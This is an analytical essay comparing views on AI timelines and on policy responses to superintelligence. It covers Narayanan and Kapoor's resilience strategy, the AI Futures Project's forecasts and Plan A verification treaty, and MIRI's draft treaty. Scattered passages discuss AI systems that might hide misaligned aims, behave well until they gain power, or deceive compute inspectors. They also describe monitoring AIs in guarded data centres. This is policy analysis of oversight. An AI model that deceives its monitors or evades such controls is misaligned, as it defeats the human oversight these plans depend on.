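Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, firms deciding to use those products, and the longer process by which the products change how a whole economy works. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen. For example, factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had rebuilt their factories around the production line, retrained their workers and given them more freedom to organise the work.

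About 40% of American adults had tried generative AI within two years of its first mass-market release, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor don't accept this as proof of faster adoption, because computers were expensive and a person who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user. Economic figures have so far supported their view. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan note that the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about the dangers of AI, accepts their account of the economy. American growth had been about average and unemployment was below 5%.

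The companies that build AI are an exception, because they can use a new model the day it is ready. OpenAI has said that the tenth of its researchers who use coding agents most went from about $1,000 worth a day to more than $7,000 over the summer of 2026. If a dangerous system comes from automated AI research, its builders need to change only how they themselves work, so how quickly hospitals and law firms adopt AI doesn't matter.

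Slow adoption also gives no protection against criminals. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can do harm without the slow organisational change a company has to go through. Their hope of limiting that harm depends on defenders getting more out of the same tools than attackers do.

They also argue that control depends on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and that even a capable machine has little of it until people hand it over. They expect an organisation to give an AI system important decisions only after it has proved reliable in lesser ones. If so, a system would need years of increasing responsibility, as well as ability, to become dangerous. They acknowledge that a deceptive system might behave well until it had power, but they regard deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it. The argument is weakest where a system acquires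 access that nobody meant to give it.

### How Patel changed his mind

Patel had been one of the best-known people predicting a longer wait. He had argued for a year and a half that models' poor ability to learn limited their usefulness. He says that earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he moved his estimate to 2030 or sooner, called 2027 plausible, and wrote that AI might match the best human AI researchers within months.

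AI's progress in mathematics did the most to change his mind. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could barely solve problems from a high-school competition, and in 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026 they began to answer open questions, though perhaps only ones that no human had seriously attempted. Then in the autumn an AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Two years before, Patel had asked Anthropic's chief executive why models that knew so much made no discoveries by connecting what they knew, but now they were making hundreds of such discoveries.

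The philosopher Toby Ord points out that mathematics is more than proof, and that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel agrees, but says that if a machine can solve a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, they may matter less than people think. He argues that they matter least in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, so they may value an elegant new concept more than a hundred settled conjectures, whereas an AI company wants a training recipe that works, even if nobody can explain it.

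His example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which researchers at Google published in 2017. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes someone could have invented it two years earlier, because the main ideas were already known. A system that kept trying combinations of known ideas might find many such inventions.

Patel stands by his earlier observations. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel 2026), he accepts a complaint from a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like what Patel describes. He says current models are worse than people at almost everything, and that routine coding is a small fraction of an industry that is itself a small part of the economy. But he has changed his mind about which jobs AI must do before progress speeds up, and now thinks it only needs to be good at AI research.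 If AI's work on that research compresses all the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into a year, he argues, the resulting systems will learn well enough to do the other jobs too.

Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that a machine can improve on a measure only after somebody has defined a good one, and that most of the work is turning vague goals into measures that models can't cheat. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also commissioned a study of the progress made between 2019 and 2026 in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It found that better data explained more of that progress than better network designs. The data had improved mainly because machine-learning researchers had found better ways to filter it and generate more, which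 took no expertise in any other subject.

That answers Wu only in part. The study used public datasets, and the companies may depend more heavily on outside experts for the later stages of training, when models learn to do professional work. Patel's case also relies on research whose results can be scored, at which agents already excel. Welleck's and Kapoor's agents failed at choosing what to pursue and judging whether it had worked. If AI companies need much of that judgement, Patel's dates are too early. His argument still seriously weakens the case for a long wait, because he grants nearly all the weaknesses that case relies on and shows that they might not delay anything.

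### Adapting instead of suppressing

If change is slow, societies can correct problems as they arise. Narayanan and Kapoor call their strategy resilience. Following the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, they define it as a system's capacity to deal with harm. This includes steps taken before any harm occurs to reduce the damage when it does.

Kapoor and Narayanan's favourite precedent is computer security. In the early days of the internet, teenagers brought down major shopping sites and search engines, and self-spreading programs caused billions of dollars of damage. Software companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing their products automatically and getting better at issuing fixes, and governments didn't restrict computers. For years, anyone has been able to download free tools that find flaws far faster than a person can, and these have mainly helped defenders. To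 guard against biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan would concentrate on the steps an attacker takes outside the computer, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

Narayanan and Kapoor group resilience policies by whether each would still help if their view of AI turned out to be wrong. Early warning systems, whistleblower protection, more technical expertise in government and stronger democratic institutions, including a free press, would be useful in any future. Open release of powerful models and more competition between developers are riskier, because they would spread power if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing these too, cautiously, while governments get better at changing course.

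Kapoor and Narayanan object to suppression first because it would be hard to enforce. Many people already know how to build capable models, and more can afford to as training costs fall. They see no bottleneck in AI equivalent to the enriched uranium that nuclear inspectors can look for, and they think restrictions keep a new capability out of general circulation for a few months at most. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to license models, ban open ones and perhaps restrict where researchers can travel, and these controls would have to get stricter as the technology got cheaper.

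Suppression also concentrates power. If only a few licensed companies may build strong AI, everyone depends on the same few models and shares their flaws, as users of Microsoft Windows did when worms spread through it in the 2000s. Only the companies' own staff can study the systems closely, and the state gains lasting power over what people may build and publish. American officials once tried to restrict encryption software, arguing that criminals would use it, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of those rules, and online banking came to depend on encryption.

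LeCun opposes slowing down simply because he doesn't see the danger. He has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In Seoul in October, he said that outside mathematics and software, AI mostly replays what people already know. He added that no all-powerful machine can suddenly appear, because AI advances gradually in many fields (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). But exempting mathematics and software concedes a lot, because they are the main ingredients of AI research.

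De Garis also expected decades of gradual progress, with alarming incidents along the way. He thought each incident would bring war closer by recruiting more people to the Terrans, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would investigate it and fix the cause, as after a plane crash. They differ on whether some mistake could be beyond repair. De Garis's Terrans believe that one finished artilect would end human control for good, so no number of successful repairs before then would reassure them. Narayanan denies that any single laboratory achievement would suddenly change everything.

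A distant date by itself favours patience. If the danger is 30 years away, a government that waits five will know more about whether it is real and still have 25 in which to act. A strike now would be made without that knowledge and could not be undone. But governments also need to use the time to prepare, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they have done little so far. Resilience needs new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, which the American federal government is not known for doing well. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that governments that neglect resilience may be forced into the drastic measures it was meant to avoid.

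### The early tail

The AI Futures Project rejects the strategy because it disagrees with the timescale. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start to improve itself within 2 to 10 years and become capable enough to make every argument about its limits irrelevant. Someone who doubts that forecast can still take the objection seriously, since even Erdil's figures leave a real chance of an explosion far too soon for slow institutional repair.

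Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such percentages have no sound basis. An insurer can estimate the risk of car accidents from millions of past cases, and a poker player can calculate odds from the deck, but nobody has data on past intelligence explosions or a reliable model of one. Estimates of AI risk differ by a factor of ten or more, and they argue that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on a number that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that do some good, or at least no harm, whichever view of AI is right.

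They also acknowledge that they could be wrong. Narayanan said in July that their framework holds "unless and until" the trend breaks, for example because AI starts improving itself. In November Kapoor and colleagues announced a research organisation, STABL, which will regularly test whether AI can do open-ended research, partly to give early warning. Erdil thinks it is too early for a pause, but he and Kokotajlo agree that if the world may need a treaty, the United States should stop antagonising China now.

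Refusing to estimate a probability doesn't remove the need to act on one. Suppose a precaution costs C whatever happens, and prevents a loss of B only if an explosion comes early and the precaution works. It is worth taking if

p × e × B > C

where p is the chance of an early explosion and e the chance that the precaution works in that case. If p is 15% and e is one in three, B has to be more than 20 times C. Rules for reporting accidents would easily pass, since they cost little. Pauses and licences are harder to judge, because their costs include the concentration of power that Narayanan and Kapoor fear. A war would cost so much that hardly any plausible B could justify it at these odds.

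The tail therefore gives little support to de Garis's strike, but it does weaken the case for one part of the resilience strategy, the open release of powerful models. A government can repeal a reporting rule or cancel a research grant if the trend changes, but nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it for anyone to download. A promise to change course later is therefore least useful for open release, even though that policy would need it most.

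## A few years away, so slow it down by agreement now

Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions will have decades to adjust to AI. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project expect AI to take over AI research within a few years and become superintelligent soon afterwards. They want the United States and China to agree on a slower pace before that happens. Theirs is the fullest statement of this view, with a forecast that anyone can recalculate and a year-by-year plan for the agreement.

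### Three numbers and a date

The forecast is built around the Automated Coder, the AI that a leading company would keep in preference to its human programmers. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project dates this milestone by extending the trend in coding uplift. The simplest version of the model assumes that the excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate. If u is uplift today, U the uplift of an Automated Coder and d the doubling time, the wait is

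d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months for the excess over 1, and a target uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, that puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028. Uplift should reach 3 in January 2027, 5 in June and 9 in November, so good measurements could be enough to spot a mistake well before spring 2028.

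The other inputs in the table also appear in the update and come from staff surveys at Anthropic, a study by METR (an organisation that tests AI systems), and the group's own larger model.

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Doublings needed | Wait | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 months | Spring 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 months | Late 2027 |
| Target of 32 | 4.95 | 25 months | September 2028 |
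| Uplift today of 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 months | Spring 2029 |
| Uplift today of 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 months | Spring 2030 |

Kokotajlo's date depends more on the doubling time than on today's uplift. Someone who thinks AI makes programmers only 4% faster starts with an excess one twenty-fifth of Kokotajlo's, but gets a date only two years later, because fewer than five doublings make up the difference. If the excess took ten months to double, the Automated Coder would arrive in early 2030, and if it stopped growing, this method would give no date. A sceptic would probably question both inputs, since Kokotajlo relies partly on the same surveys for each.

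### Compute, revenue and the length of tasks

The group's larger model derives the growth that the simple one assumes. It uses "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better software, so a more efficient algorithm counts as extra chips. Effective compute grows as companies buy chips and hire researchers, and it grows faster as AI speeds up the research. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve, so uplift rises almost exponentially at first, then faster as the Automated Coder gets close. The uplift when the Automated Coder arrives is calculated instead of being an input, and it is 32 in the median case. Kokotajlo prefers 20 because an AI that can do every coding task may still do some of them less efficiently than a person.

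The group first set the threshold for the Automated Coder by time horizon, METR's measure of how long a coding task AI can complete, counted in the time a person would need. This method has two serious weaknesses: nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, and forecasters disagree about whether time horizons are doubling faster over time. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the setting for this second question alone could move the Automated Coder's date from 2028 to 2049. The METR note replaces the group's 33 parameters with 8. Its date of about 2032 is for automating nearly all AI research, a more demanding milestone than automating coding.

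Another method uses revenue, so it doesn't depend on anyone's impression of how much faster they work. The leading AI developer's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one scale. The forecasters extend that relationship to guess how much a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder. They don't expect revenue to keep growing tenfold a year, as Anthropic's has. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that naively extending that trend would take Anthropic to $10 trillion a year within two years. Revenue is an indirect measure of ability because it also depends on prices and on how many chips a company sets aside for customers.

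All three methods give similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the methods only estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The same model then determines when companies will have that much, and the same three people chose all the inputs. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit they may have leaned towards their existing views, and Eli Lifland had seen the simple model's results before he set his uplift figures.

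### From coding to superintelligence

An AI that writes all the code still has to choose which experiments to run. The group calls this skill research taste, and its forecast of takeoff depends most on how quickly AI acquires it. In an earlier comparison by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's inputs gave one year between the Automated Coder and superintelligence. Changing only the rate at which research taste improves, from his estimate of 3.0 to Lifland's 2.1, lengthened the gap to 1.75 years.

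Adding those gaps to spring 2028 puts superintelligence in spring 2029 or early 2030. This sum is rough because the group has changed its model since the comparison. The model now includes the time needed to train new systems with new algorithms, which slows takeoff somewhat, and Lifland has raised his 2.1 to 2.3. But the result is close to the group's other dates. In July Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, and in the group's scenario superintelligence arrives in 2030 unless governments intervene.

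The authors also disagree about the Automated Coder, which Lifland expects later than Kokotajlo does. Lifland allows for undiscovered mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data, but he attributes most of the remaining difference to intuition. Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this overconfident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%, so even one of the authors sees a one-in-five chance that the milestone is more than eight years away.

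By November the group thought that even the Superhuman AI Researcher, which comes after the Automated Coder, would probably arrive in 2027. In the simple model, an uplift of 2 in August 2026 can reach 20 before the end of 2027 only if the excess doubles in less than about 3.9 months. Kokotajlo's August inputs were therefore too slow to match the group's later forecast.

### Whether the plan would start in time

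All these dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. Until August the forecasters hadn't agreed on this assumption, and some had been predicting what would actually happen, including any government action. To estimate how much time opponents have, we need to know when the technology would arrive if no one suppressed it, and the dates now show that. The assumption also makes the estimate cautious, since a war or a chip shortage could give opponents more time than the forecast shows.

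The group's plan for using that time depends on American politics. In its scenario, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election and the new administration negotiates with China in 2029. Kokotajlo estimated in July that there is an even chance AI will be doing all AI research before the new president takes office. On his inputs, superintelligence would then be less than a year away, and the November forecast leaves even less time. The equipment for checking compliance would take one to two years to develop. To have it ready when the new president takes office, engineers would have to start during 2027, under a government that has not yet agreed to the plan.

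Kokotajlo has since changed his proposal. He told Rodriguez that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Domestic rules would not require China's agreement, and he argues that they would slow China too, because Chinese developers mostly follow American advances. The AI Futures Project published proposals for such rules in August, and on 30 September he testified to a Senate subcommittee.

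### Counting the chips

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes the agreement in a story that runs from the present to 2040. The group calls it Plan A because they think it should happen, though they don't predict that it will. They assume the American government makes good decisions throughout, but try to portray China and everyone else realistically.

In the story, a series of alarming incidents convinces the American government that it has lost control of events. It worries that China will overtake American companies if it slows only them, so it proposes joint rules. China accepts, partly because it has similar fears and partly because it is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position.

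Both countries then declare their data centres and stop all new training runs. Companies can still run the models they already have, and inspectors check that the chips are doing nothing else. This temporary pause gives the negotiators time to agree on permanent rules.

In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the Plan A scenario, explains how two governments that expect each other to cheat could still make a deal. They would start with new chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories make them, all in the United States, China or countries that depend on one of the two. Each government would put inspectors in the factories and allow sales only to licensed buyers.

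Investigators then look for existing chips. Most are in enormous data centres with large power supplies, and investigators can trace many of the others through sales records. This search would find an estimated 98.5% of them. Owners move these chips to licensed sites, where the other country's inspectors can install monitoring equipment.

The monitoring has to show what the chips are doing without giving away every commercial secret. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes one way to do it. Devices on the network cables record the data that passes between machines, and the operator commits to those records so that it can't alter them later. Inspectors pick random samples and repeat the recorded work on computers with no outside connection. If the results don't match, the original machines were doing something else. Repeating only a small sample keeps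 the cost low. Kokotajlo estimates that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add between 0.1% and 1% to the price of each new data centre.

### A rising ceiling

Once the checks work, training resumes under a limit on how capable a system may be. The two governments raise this limit together. Each regulates its own companies, so there is no world AI authority. Other countries with major AI programmes or parts of the chip industry join later.

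Under the plan in *A short summary of AI 2040*, companies can go on competing and selling AI, and what customers type into a chatbot stays private. But developers have to publish their algorithms, training methods and safety techniques, so that outsiders can spot dangerous practices and see what values a company is training into its systems. It advises against publishing the finished models, because a secret project could use one as a starting point, and in its default forecast AI goes from matching top experts at everything to superintelligence in only two months.

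Life would still change quickly under the plan. The scenario has the economy growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and governments capping growth at one doubling a year. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid jobs, and everyone else lives on a dividend from AI's profits. These projections are among the most disputable parts of the scenario, but the agreement doesn't depend on them, because inspectors could count chips just as well in an economy that grew by 3% a year.

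In the mid-2030s the two governments stop raising the ceiling and hold it at roughly the level of the best human experts. They then put vast numbers of these AIs to work on alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the aims its makers intend. People don't have to trust the AIs at first, because the AIs work in guarded data centres with outside connections so slow that smuggling a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries also watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Researchers use the AIs' work to build systems that people have better reasons to trust. The pause continues if alignment is still unsolved.

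One reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the plan doubts that such a pause could last, arguing that with millions of expert-level AIs at work, someone would produce superintelligence within a few years. The ceiling is meant to prevent this by allowing the AIs to propose a more powerful successor but forbidding anyone to train one. That works only as long as the inspectors can see nearly all the chips.

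### Why 2040

The plan would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 because the authors think alignment needs years that the race would not allow. Kokotajlo worries most about failures that tests don't reveal, because an AI with the wrong aims might hide those aims. He expects developers to stop several times along the way and redo some training from the beginning. He thinks even ten years would probably be too short if people did all the research, but a few years might be enough with the help of a billion trustworthy expert-level AIs thinking at a hundred times human speed.

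The authors expect the agreement to fail eventually, so they don't ask for fifty years. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted about three decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Hidden chips become more dangerous with time, and so does ordinary progress, which steadily reduces the computing power a dangerous system needs. Alexander adds a reason the scenario leaves out, which is that delay makes AI safer but leaves people exposed for longer to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that AI might help to prevent.

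The year is therefore provisional, and Alexander would let trustworthy AIs take until 2100 if they said they needed it. He also expects governments to give them a final say over nuclear weapons around 2040, while elected leaders still make ordinary policy. Handing over that power would make the agreement less likely to collapse, but would be very hard to reverse if the tests of trustworthiness had missed something.

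### Whether governments would agree

The authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A, or something like it, at only 5 to 20%. Kokotajlo thinks that even then there is a 15% chance of total catastrophe. That leaves a 4 to 17% chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid total catastrophe. He recommends it because he thinks every alternative is worse.

The authors expect the leading AI companies to fight the plan, since it would make them publish their research and give up their lead. They assume that the American government acts wisely, so they say little about how it would overcome that opposition. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement raised the possibility that a government frightened enough to sign such a deal would take over the companies. That might make slowing down easier, but it would concentrate control of AI in a few hands, which is one of the things Plan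 A is meant to prevent.

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that people who don't expect superintelligence have no reason to accept these drawbacks. He disagrees with them about the danger but thinks they should oppose the plan openly. He tells critics who say America or China would never sign to work out an alternative, but that doesn't make either country more likely to sign.

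Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the plan, gives a better reply. He argues that governments would benefit even from a partial version. Verification and openness about research would be useful even if the ceiling were lower or higher, or if there were no agreed date for superintelligence. This makes the low odds less discouraging, because the equipment and the inspectors' experience would remain if negotiations failed.

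### Hidden chips

Suppose China signs the agreement and secretly keeps 1.5% of its chips, the share that investigators are likely to miss. The paper calculates that a project on that scale would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival could resist its holder.

A rough check, not the group's own, gives a similar answer. The authors estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, so its speed is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.7. A secret project with 1.5% of the chips would have about 1/67 of the compute, and 67 to the power 0.7 is about 19, so an explosion that would take one year with all the chips would take the project about 19 years.

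The answer depends heavily on how many chips the inspectors miss. If a country hid 10% of its chips, the same calculation would give five years. The secret project would also have everyone else's published algorithms, which the calculation doesn't include. Plan A is therefore safest if governments count chips before years of production and smuggling have scattered them.

The paper's reply is that AI companies already run several secret projects with far more than 1.5% of the chips, so anyone who fears what a hidden project might do has even more reason to fear the present situation. This is a fair answer as long as the agreement holds, but it doesn't cover what happens if the agreement fails after ten years of building data centres.

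### A faster explosion if the deal fails

Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, centres his criticism on that case. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he points out that the plan holds back software but lets companies go on building data centres. Total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the plan's own estimate of how much each tenfold increase in compute speeds up an intelligence explosion, one would be 25 times as fast in 2033 and about 600 times as fast in 2040. Progress that would have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

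The estimate suggesting that cheating would be slow therefore also suggests that a collapse would be very fast. Companies would also have a public stock of algorithms that the two governments had judged too dangerous to use. A government that broke the agreement could use them all at once. Its rivals would know this, and any that suspected a breach would be tempted to act first.

An intelligence explosion would probably take longer than a day. One reader objects, in a comment under the *LessWrong* copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, that some steps take a fixed time however many chips a project has. If only 5% of a year's work can't go faster, the explosion takes at least 18 days. That weakens Davidson's most dramatic figure but not his argument, since 18 days would still be far too short for diplomacy.

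How much this matters depends on what would happen without Plan A. If an uncontrolled explosion is coming anyway and will almost certainly kill everyone, making it faster adds little danger. But if Erdil is right that a shortage of compute might prevent an explosion altogether, the plan could supply the missing compute and enable the explosion it was designed to avoid. A government that doubts Kokotajlo's forecast therefore has a particular reason to worry about this part of his plan.

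### Destroying the data centres

The plan addresses this problem with what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. Each country puts its new data centres where its rival can easily destroy them. In the story, the American ones are in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada, and the chips stop working unless the rival keeps sending them permission to continue. If either side breaks the agreement, both lose what they have built since signing it, and the race restarts from roughly where it was. Both sides therefore consent in advance to a form of attack, and Kokotajlo hopes that destroying remote, mostly unstaffed buildings would not start a war.

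Davidson doubts it would work in practice. The inspectors would have to detect a breach within days, possibly while millions of expert-level AIs were looking for ways to deceive them. The rival would have to destroy the data centres before troops arrived to defend them or the cheater copied its best models elsewhere. The rival's leaders would also have to be willing to give the order, and he worries most that they wouldn't be.

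He argues that the comparison with nuclear deterrence weakens the case for the plan. A nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other side would retaliate. Under Plan A, China would have to destroy America's data centres knowing that it would lose its own. Because robots could soon rebuild the data centres, it would also have to destroy chip factories and much of the automated industry, which by then would be most of the economy. China would even fall further behind, because by 2040 the plan would have raised its computing power from about a tenth of America's to more than half, and the destruction would return it to a tenth.

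Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval. This would prevent hesitation but leave nobody able to stop a false alarm. A separate critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, criticizes the plan for having no procedure for settling disputes before the destruction starts. One of the plan's authors replied that governments could adopt a better structure if someone proposed one, and that muddling through with open research would still improve on the present. The two criticisms are hard to address together because a fair hearing takes time and Davidson's scenario allows only days.

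Davidson would rather freeze the number of chips and let software improve slowly. He concedes that improved software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and that developers might have to improve small models with methods that make the models' reasoning harder for people to follow. But if the approach failed, governments could switch on more chips, whereas it would be very hard to persuade them to destroy chips that were earning money. He says he is sympathetic to Plan A overall and agrees that AI will have to slow down at some point.

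*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* calls his criticism constructive and accepts much of its logic. Thomas Larsen, another of the plan's authors, argues in a supplement that building more data centres is a good idea only if more compute brings large safety benefits and both the checks and the threat of destruction are reliable. Nobody has tested whether the threat is reliable, and a full test would require destroying something.

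The authors' main argument against stopping AI development altogether is that even a well-run stop might collapse within about a decade and lead to another dangerous race. But if agreements are that fragile, it matters a great deal how much computing power exists when one collapses. A stop that also froze chip production would leave roughly the amount it started with, whereas Plan A would leave up to ten thousand times as much unless the rivals carried out their threat.

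## The date cannot be known, so stop before the danger is near

Daniel Kokotajlo's plan starts from a forecast, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, doubts that anyone can make such a forecast accurately enough to plan by. It wants governments to halt the most advanced AI work now, until researchers know how to do it safely, which may take decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI give their reason in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A halt that comes even a month late would be worthless if they are right that a superintelligence built by anything like today's methods would kill everybody.

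### Why ignorance would be a reason to stop

In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it can be easy to see that a technology is coming but impossible to predict when. They compare AI to the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard, who was the first to predict nuclear chain reactions, warned the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939, but he couldn't have told them that the first one would be ready to test in six years.

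Opponents who say the date cannot be known distrust late dates as much as early ones. Wilbur Wright once said gloomily that powered flight was a thousand years away. In 1903 the *New York Times* predicted it would take one to ten million years, and the Wright brothers flew about two months later.

In November 2025 MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty and commentary by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. It gives practical reasons for not waiting. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to watch everyone who runs it as well as anyone who might train another, which takes much more intrusive inspection. Each year of delay also lets chips spread more widely and gives governments time to build large secret data centres, which probably didn't exist in 2025.

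MIRI can't say when a dangerous system will arrive, so it is trying to bring forward the date when opponents can act.

### What the draft treaty bans

The main limits apply to training runs, measured by the total number of arithmetic operations they use.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in advance, and it may use only techniques on an approved list |
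| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10<sup>23</sup> | Banned |

Companies had already trained models above the ceiling. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10<sup>24</sup>. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They instead chose an amount of training computation at which existing models hadn't proved dangerous, and they describe their numbers as guesses for negotiators to revise.

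To enforce the limits, each country would have 120 days to move any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into declared sites that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s together cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, so a hobbyist couldn't easily break the ban by accident, and a small group trying to cheat would need a long time.

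A limit on computing power stops working if researchers learn to build equally capable AI with less of it, so the treaty also restricts research. Governments would have to stop work on much better training methods for general-purpose AI, on ways to spread training over many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. They couldn't fund, publish or teach any research that the treaty's technical staff classed as prohibited. A footnote suggests that governments might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

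Companies could keep running their existing models. They could also develop specialised AI for medicine, driving or industry, and the treaty's technical staff could exempt some of that work from the training limits.

Kokotajlo's plan relies on expert-level AIs to work out how to make superintelligence safe. Scher and colleagues think this would be a gamble. The first such AIs might not be able to solve the problem, and any that could might be too dangerous to build. People might also be unable to tell whether the AIs were trying to help.

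### Who enforces it and when it ends

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. A technical body would carry out the inspections and could change the limits, but either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the whole council approved it.

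Surprise inspections also need the whole council's approval, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of itself. A refusal would look very suspicious, and the other country would still have its spies and satellites. But these two countries are the best able to cheat, so they are the ones the treaty most needs to be able to inspect.

Checking compliance with the research ban would require monitoring researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

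This makes Kapoor and Narayanan's worry about lasting state power more serious, since a government could use the same machinery against people it disliked. Scher and colleagues accept that risk but think the alternative is worse. Without a treaty, they expect a private company to build superintelligence, and perhaps one to ten people would control it, if anyone did.

Countries outside the treaty would be unable to buy AI chips from members. Members could impose sanctions on anyone who kept working towards superintelligence, and then use other means to disrupt the work. Scher and colleagues think the treaty has to cover the whole world. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both the United States and China would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else did.

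The treaty has no end date. Governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had spent years solving alignment problems and agreed on which methods work. They might also require strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to continue development. Because either founding member could veto any relaxation, the halt would continue by default.

One part of the draft treaty is already out of date. It lets existing models keep running because in August 2025 they didn't seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. If that is roughly right, governments signing the treaty today would also have to control how companies use their existing models, which Scher and colleagues had hoped to avoid by acting early.

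### What AI researchers have predicted

MIRI's case depends on whether people can predict when a dangerous system will be built. The largest source of evidence is a series of surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The surveys collect forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, not when a dangerous system will, and their wording has changed little since 2016.

In the first, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 352 researchers replied, or 21% of those invited. One question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, ignoring cases such as jury service where being human is a requirement. Another was when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

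| Survey | Replies | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2058 | About 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2058 figure comes from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which also describes a smaller survey from 2019. Some of the people who had answered in 2016 took part again, and over three years of rapid progress their combined date for even odds of human-level AI had moved from 2062 to 2076. The new participants' date was 2060, which on its own made opinion seem stable.

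Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for machines being able to do every task moved 13 years closer. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys probably explains much of the change. If a single product could shift the field's combined forecast by more than a decade, the earlier agreement on about 2060 can't have had much evidence behind it.

### Why one survey gave both 2047 and 2116

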